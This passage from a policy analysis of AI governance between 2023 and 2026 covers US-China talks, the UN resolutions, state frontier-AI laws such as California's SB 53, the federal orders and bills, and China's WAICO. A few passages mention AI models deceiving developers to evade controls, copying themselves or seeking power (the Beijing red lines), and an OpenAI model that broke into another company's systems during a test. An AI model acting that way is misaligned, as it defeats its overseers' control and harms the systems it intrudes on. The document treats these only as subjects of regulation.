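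The two governments' readouts of the meeting differ in emphasis. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) focuses on safe and trustworthy AI and the need to keep talking. It also records American concern about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", without giving an example. The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, calls for the United Nations to lead on global rules, and it protests against American "restrictions and pressure". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) connects that protest to the chip controls and to Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI.

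Four attendees later gave a blunter account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. The Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The two sides issued no joint statement.

Sullivan visited Wang near Beijing in August 2024, and according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. The omission proves little, but it was China, the side usually blamed for dismissing the subject, that announced another round. Neither side published a date, and no second round took place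 before Biden left office.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China cooperated more smoothly at the UN in New York. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) records that it passed without a vote. China was among the 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

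On 1 July the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a Chinese-led resolution that urges rich countries to help poorer ones develop and use AI. The United States co-sponsored it. Bloomberg (2024) described the resolution as non-binding and largely symbolic, and as part of a contest between the two countries for influence over AI.

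Both descriptions seem fair. Each government gave up almost nothing by endorsing the other's priorities, since the resolutions are not binding and exclude military AI. The shared language also did little to help the direct talks. In Geneva, American officials spoke of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase from a resolution that China had co-sponsored less than two months earlier, but the talks still went badly.

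### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, after Donald Trump had won the US election. The main result was that both presidents affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

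This was a change for China. The State Department had been pressing Beijing and Moscow since at least that spring to match an American declaration that only humans would make such decisions. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had refused only weeks earlier to sign an international text on military AI from a meeting in Seoul. Sullivan would not say what had changed, only that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside and now did.

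The sentence covers less than some later descriptions imply. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but command and control also includes the systems that detect a launch, interpret the data and carry orders. If AI software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but would base it on a false report. The statement also provides no way for either country to check what the other has installed.

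MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the statement on human control of nuclear weapons was never a formal agreement. Each government already wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to say so. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He thought the greater danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area. The statement showed that they could agree on something, and it is still the clearest result of the Biden-era talks.

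### What the unofficial talks produced

Scientists and former officials made more progress on paper than the governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China, North America and Europe, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Each of their first four meetings ended with a public statement:

| Place | Date | Main proposals |
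|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England | October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines on self-copying or self-improvement, seeking power, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception |
| Venice | September 2024 | Agreements on preparing for emergencies; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
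| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety assurances before deployment; red lines that others can verify; research on AI that is safe by design |

The statements became more practical over time. Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. By the Venice meeting, the participants were discussing how governments might enforce such a rule and warn each other when something went wrong.

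The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a second channel since 2019, focused on national security. R. David Edelman, an American participant, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that serving officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion, so outsiders work through possible overlaps in policy, and governments can adopt the results or deny any connection with them. Ryan Hass, another participant, described progress as jagged and said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in the same week as the Geneva talks.

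It is hard to trace official policy to the unofficial talks. The best candidate is the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Experts had been discussing the issue for some time, and a week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, proposed that the two governments take it up. But the US government was already asking China for this commitment, so the statement can be explained without the unofficial talks. Those talks may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the idea, though no public record shows that they did.

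It is also hard to show that the Beijing red lines influenced later work. Tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in 2025 cover four of the five subjects, with no close match for power-seeking. But Western companies were by then testing for most of the same dangers, and the laboratory could have taken its list from them. The idea of an emergency communication line did not originate with the Venice statement, since the governments had discussed one at Woodside ten months earlier. Official texts have more clearly influenced unofficial work. For example, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed extending the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules for assessing risk, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

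### 2025: two plans and no official channel

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. Many people in Washington saw AI as a race that only one country could win, so talks with China seemed pointless or even harmful to them.

In July 2025 the two governments published national plans within three days of each other. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, aimed at global dominance in AI and called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* gave the United Nations the central role, and the Chinese premier proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation. Both plans encouraged open models, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that the American plan credited such models with "geostrategic value". The two governments were competing here too, since each hoped that other countries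 would build on its own companies' models.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. They agreed to a truce in their trade war that covered tariffs, rare earths and some export restrictions. The Chinese summary listed AI as a promising area for cooperation, alongside others such as telecom fraud and infectious diseases, but the presidents did not set up talks on AI. According to AI Safety in China, the two countries went two years without formally discussing AI risks, until the presidents agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026.

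### Why the first attempt stalled

The most common explanations are export controls, the choice of officials and disagreement about the risk. Each does more to explain why the Geneva session went badly than why there was no second one.

Export controls dominated China's side of the conversation. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Chinese officials came to Geneva wanting the controls lifted, and that a "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease them in return for Chinese safety measures, was rejected that year. The controls also made American warnings harder to believe. Sullivan thinks Beijing naturally sees a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Yet the dispute didn't prevent agreement on a narrow subject where neither side had to give anything up. In Lima, Xi objected to the controls and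 Biden defended them on the same day that they agreed on nuclear weapons.

One explanation popular in Washington is that China sent the **wrong officials**. MacCarthy and Schonander contrast a team of American technical experts with a Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials, as does Singer. The attendance lists only partly support this. China sent its science and industry ministries and the CAC, which had been reviewing chatbots for nine months and probably had more experience of approving AI products than anyone on the American side. The Americans Chhabra and Center worked mainly on technology policy, according to Project Syndicate. The lists don't show the skills of the people each ministry sent, so the Chinese team may still have lacked specialists. The clearest mismatch was in the leadership, because China's team was led by a diplomat responsible for relations with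 North America, who had every reason to treat AI as one more dispute with Washington.

Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation. He was not in government at the time, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that months of preparation had preceded it. Both accounts could be right, since the governments could have spent months arranging a meeting without agreeing on its purpose. The briefings before Geneva support Hass's view that the meeting was poorly prepared, because American officials publicly excluded the subject that Chinese officials most wanted to discuss.

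**Disagreement about the risk** fits the record best. It explains why the Chinese officials found talk of runaway AI abstract, and why the two governments could agree about nuclear weapons, a danger both already understood. But Chinese scientists had signed the Beijing red lines two months before Geneva, and their government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions loss of control. Chinese officials had therefore heard of the risk, even if they gave it a low priority. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in highly capable AI as it claimed. If he is right, some of the indifference may have been a bargaining position.

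There is a simpler explanation for why no second round took place. The governments agreed in August to meet again but never publicly set a date, and after the American election Trump's team let the dialogue lapse. Sullivan has an interest in this account because it places much of the failure after his time in office, and the Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to arrange another session. Still, a disastrous first meeting can't be the whole reason, because both governments were still working together on AI in Lima.

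The revival of the talks in 2026 suggests that a shared sense of danger mattered more than a settlement over chips. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the May summit, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*, but they still agreed to resume AI talks. By then Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. This evidence is only partial, because the United States also cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several Chinese companies around the time of the summit.

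## State laws and federal policy in the United States, 2023 to 2026

The United States has most of the leading AI developers but no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. Congress has considered several bills, and the hardest question has been whether a federal law should override existing state laws. For now, developers are subject to those state laws, to promises they made to the White House, and to presidential orders, which a later president can revoke.

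### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Within three days he had also told agencies to remove regulatory obstacles to American leadership in AI (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Yicai).

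The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, but later state bills also used high compute thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces those thresholds to Biden's order.

### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have placed duties on both developers and companies that rent out computing power, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Their report favoured transparency, as does the law Newsom signed a year after the veto, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according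 to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue would be exempt from these duties, but it would still have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

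A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework similar to the one that signatories of the Seoul commitments promised. The framework covers thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers. California can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but the company can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

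A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

SB 53 goes further than the Chinese and European rules on models that developers use internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from these models, by default every three months. This gives a government some view of models before release, a period that China's filing rules don't cover and that the EU's research exemption may exclude from its rules.

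The definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. It generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test meant to provoke such behavior. An incident like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test, might not qualify.

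Employees who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, are protected from retaliation. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

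Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just big enough to count as large, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company is many times higher.

### How federal rules can count as compliance

SB 53 also gives an example of how one regime can recognize another. If a federal agency issues guidance on reporting AI incidents, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate that guidance by regulation, provided its standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal guidance instead, and meeting the federal standard counts as meeting California's, even if the guidance does not require any report to California. The Office must withdraw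 the designation if the federal standard later becomes too weak.

The clause can also give legal force to a voluntary document, because once a developer has opted in, failing to meet the federal guidance violates California law. Other governments may find this useful, since much of AI safety still consists of voluntary standards.

The clause covers only incident reporting. A developer must still publish its framework and protect whistleblowers under California's rules, regardless of federal action. The recognition is also one-way, since nothing obliges the federal government to accept a Californian report. This makes it simpler than the mutual recognition on the ladder's fourth rung. California can judge another regime's rule by its content and reverse its decision later without negotiating a treaty. The clause does not cover foreign rules, which would be harder to recognize in this way because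 Californian courts and officials know them less well.

So far there has been little to recognize, because Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI does not deal with incident reporting by developers and Congress has not passed a law on frontier incidents. SB 53 also requires the state, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to take account of international standards and align with federal definitions where they suit the law's purpose. The act does not apply where federal law overrides it.

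### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail, so she signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The final version of 27 March 2026 closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws are aimed at developers with revenue above $500 million, as described in PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

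New York's final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protection and outside audits of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add detail by writing rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's requirements could therefore diverge from California's without another vote.

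Illinois lawmakers passed a third bill, SB 315, in 2026. All three texts use the 10²⁶ threshold and require a published safety framework, as does a draft federal bill from June of that year. The main differences, mostly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, are in the means of enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | House draft, June 2026 |
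|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required | Required, by licensed auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

CSIS finds that these laws also have the same core elements as the EU's code of practice: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. The EU code covers more models and more kinds of harm, so a company that follows it has already done much of the work needed to comply with California's law. Complying with California's law does less to prepare a company for the EU code.

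### The campaign against state laws

In 2025, the administration's allies in Congress included a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended limiting the federal AI funds that states with burdensome rules could receive. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further restrictions on funding.

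A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works only if judges side with the administration or states fear losing money. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which is not a frontier-safety law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws the administration considered cumbersome.

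### The White House testing framework

The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 made the administration more interested in testing. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of a process that would prove such models safe before release, but the order that followed was much weaker. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while some in industry wanted 14. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

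This order, number 14409, was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask for that decision, give the government early access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next. The 30 days run before release to those partners, not to the public. Nothing in this part of the order may be read to authorize mandatory licensing or approval.

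The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

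The framework appears to exist, but outsiders know it mainly from the June order and from accounts of a meeting on 4 August, when officials reviewed it with more than ten companies. 高 reports that officials exempted open-weight models for the time being. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so calling the framework "final" may have been premature. The order sets up tests only for cyber abilities, not for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, both of which California's law addresses.

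Calling the framework voluntary also understates the government's influence. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company took the models offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the result a "soft compliance" system, in which a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), had likewise observed that the June order sets up extensive procedures for a voluntary scheme. Five Democratic senators objected that companies needed clear, public rules instead of shifting instructions.

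In September, after a meeting with Trump, six companies signed a separate Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that the four points focus on independent audits and stronger internal controls. As the phrase "morally binding" suggests, the commitment leaves the companies to regulate themselves.

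### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would bring most of the duties California imposes on developers into federal law and add licensed private auditors, who would check whether developers complied and whether their safeguards were adequate. Developers would report serious incidents to CAISI, the federal testing centre.

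In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors expected this to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law on disclosing training data. States could still regulate how people use AI. The line between development and use is hard to draw. For example, a rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm concerns use but may force a company to retrain the model.

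The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers. The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It narrows the override and creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive incident reports. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collects praise from several safety groups, including some that had criticized the draft. These quotes are poor evidence of general support because a sponsor selected them, but several of the quoted groups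 also list faults they want fixed.

Senate negotiators have discussed giving the federal government stronger powers over AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have.

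None of these proposals is law. H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

### Whether Congress should override the states

OpenAI wants a single national law. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argues that a patchwork of state rules is hard to enforce and takes resources companies could spend on safety. 高 describes his plan as getting several large states to pass similar laws first, then having Congress adopt the result nationally. Trahan adds that a federal law would let the United States set the global standard.

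Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum, and that states have often acted on technology while Congress stalled. Anthropic opposes an override unless the federal replacement is at least as strong, and it supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. Google has proposed a federally supervised, industry-backed body to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favour open-weight models, oppose early limits on the models themselves.

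The argument that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for frontier models at present, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. It would become stronger if New York's regulator wrote its own detailed rules or if more states required audits on different terms. The federal government can also do things that no state can easily match, such as testing models with classified information about weapons. California evidently sees some value in uniformity, since SB 53 overrides any rule on catastrophic AI risk that its cities have adopted since January 2025.

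Timing is a better reason for caution. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, the duties California imposes could end while the federal government was still hiring staff and licensing auditors.

Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further. That would remove Carson's objection but leave companies following the strictest state's rules, which OpenAI wants to avoid. The Democrats' victory in November may improve the chances of such a law, though Trahan, a Democrat, helped write the three-year override.

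### What a foreign government can rely on

A foreign government that negotiates with Washington deals with the president, whose AI policy has been the least stable part of the American system. Biden's reporting duty ended in a day. The access period in the June order was cut by two-thirds between draft and signature, and the order expressly creates no right enforceable in court. A treaty would last longer, but it needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. An ordinary statute is easier to pass, and undoing it would take another act of Congress.

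A president may also lack the legal authority to carry out an international agreement on AI. If the United States and China agreed to prevent the release of models above a certain danger level, the federal government could not use the June order to require approval before release. Officials could press a company informally or use export controls, as they did in June, but export controls restrict access by foreigners and were not designed to stop a release to Americans. The Senate's proposed blocking power would provide a legal basis for such an agreement, so whether it becomes law matters to other countries, even though the negotiators wrote it for domestic reasons.

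State laws are more durable than executive orders, but the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and Congress could override their AI laws in a single bill. Still, a regulator in Brussels or Beijing can read the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires without signing any agreement, whereas the federal test and its threshold under the White House framework are classified. The 10²⁶ threshold and the published safety framework have lasted longest in American policy. Both have survived a change of president and now appear in the laws of two states and in the House draft, so building on them is less risky for a foreign government than relying on a presidential promise.

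## The United Nations process, the Shanghai organization and the European treaty, 2024 to 2026

A president can cancel American AI policy in a day, so other governments have reason to want arrangements that don't depend on the United States. Three took shape between 2024 and 2026. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a forum for debate. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature.

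| | UN panel and Global Dialogue | WAICO | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Agreement of 16 July 2026 | Convention opened on 5 September 2024 |
| Who may join | All 193 UN members can attend the Dialogue | Any state, with the approval of WAICO's Council | The states that negotiated it, and others by invitation |
| Main powers | Assess evidence, hold discussions | Coordinate standards, training and projects | Bind governments to protect rights |
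| Status in early December 2026 | At work | Apparently not in force: one ratification of three | Apparently not in force: one ratification of five |

### The UN's scientific panel

UN members promised both the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created them eleven months later. The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Its mandate is to assess the science of AI and leave policy to governments, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

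The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. Bengio said in the announcement from the UN (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, either on its own or through malicious users. The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

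The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel also found that the size of software task an AI agent can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, agents would handle tasks roughly three to six times as large by the next Dialogue in May 2027, so an annual report will always be somewhat out of date. The panel plans shorter briefs between reports, but the three announced so far concern the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

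### Two scientific reports with one chair

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI. The UN panel's mandate is much broader, covering education, agriculture, the economy, culture and democracy as well.

Experts at a closed meeting in July thought the two reports had helped different forums converge on a common list of risks. According to Tanner and colleagues, both reports cover job losses, biosecurity, threats to personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The same person led both projects, which makes this agreement a little less impressive.

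The safety report is probably more useful to a regulator of frontier models because it covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards in more depth. The UN panel's advantage is that the General Assembly created it, and governments in Africa and Latin America have votes there. They had little say in the process that began with 28 countries at Bletchley. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. That makes the findings easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but neither has to act on them.

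### The Geneva Dialogue and the India summit

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments took part than at any of the AI summits.

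Before the meeting, the organizers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable because two countries own nine-tenths of the largest computers, and a ministry with no technical staff can't enforce a safety rule.

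UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the Dialogue four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD (2026)). The co-chairs' summary is more cautious. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", as UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
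- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives should become more coherent and interoperable.

These are the co-chairs' observations, and governments did not negotiate them as commitments. The four areas do not include red lines or specifically mention weapons or loss of control, although one of the four plenary themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The fourth area is the most relevant to connecting regimes, but it does not identify which rules to connect.

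The United States attended at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU sent Roberto Viola, one of the Commission's most senior technology officials, who asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. US participation still matters because the UN process is the only one of the three arrangements that includes both the United States and China.

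China made a more practical proposal the same week at the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency holds in Geneva. The state research institute CAICT invited organizations worldwide to pool their resources for testing AI models. China is outside the international network of testing institutes, so this could give foreign laboratories another way to compare methods with Chinese ones. The launch announcement does not show that any of them have accepted.

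Five months earlier, in February 2026, India had hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The summit also served as preparation for Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a coalition of civil society groups, companies and academics, many from developing countries, who made submissions to the UN Dialogue during and after the Indian meeting.

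The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues point out that the panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has authorized the Dialogue to meet only once more. Unless members extend the Dialogue, the panel will continue producing evidence after the forum created to discuss it has closed. Guterres is also about to leave office, and his successor may care less about the subject.

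### How the Shanghai organization would work

Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organization at Shanghai's World AI Conference on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

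According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese foreign ministry was referring to 38 founding members. The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU country have not joined.

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The organization is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, support open-source development and promote convergence with the UN's work. It is also to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which could allow it to harmonize them. But none of its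 listed functions involves inspecting developers, testing models before release or collecting incident reports.

WAICO will have two organs, a Council of all members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of the members present to meet. It seeks consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes, fewer than half of the membership, could then carry a decision. China has no veto under this rule, though as host and founder it will have more influence than its single vote gives it.

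The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would be a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could carry a decision, though only if the other member abstained. Two governments could still adopt the organization's budget and procedures before most signatories had joined.

Members are to pay annual contributions on a scale based on their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which places each country in one of ten classes or a special class for the poorest. The Council can also consider a country's level of development. WAICO may earn money from cooperative projects and accept donations from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. An AI developer could thus help fund the body that coordinates rules for its industry. How well the Council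 polices such funding will depend on financial regulations it has yet to write. A member can leave with a year's notice but must first settle its debts.

China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). No other government appears to have ratified it by early December, so WAICO still needs two more ratifications before it legally exists.

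So far, the results are mostly offers from China. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University, mentions 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Xi Jinping also promised cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings. China could provide all of this without an international organization.

### The European treaty

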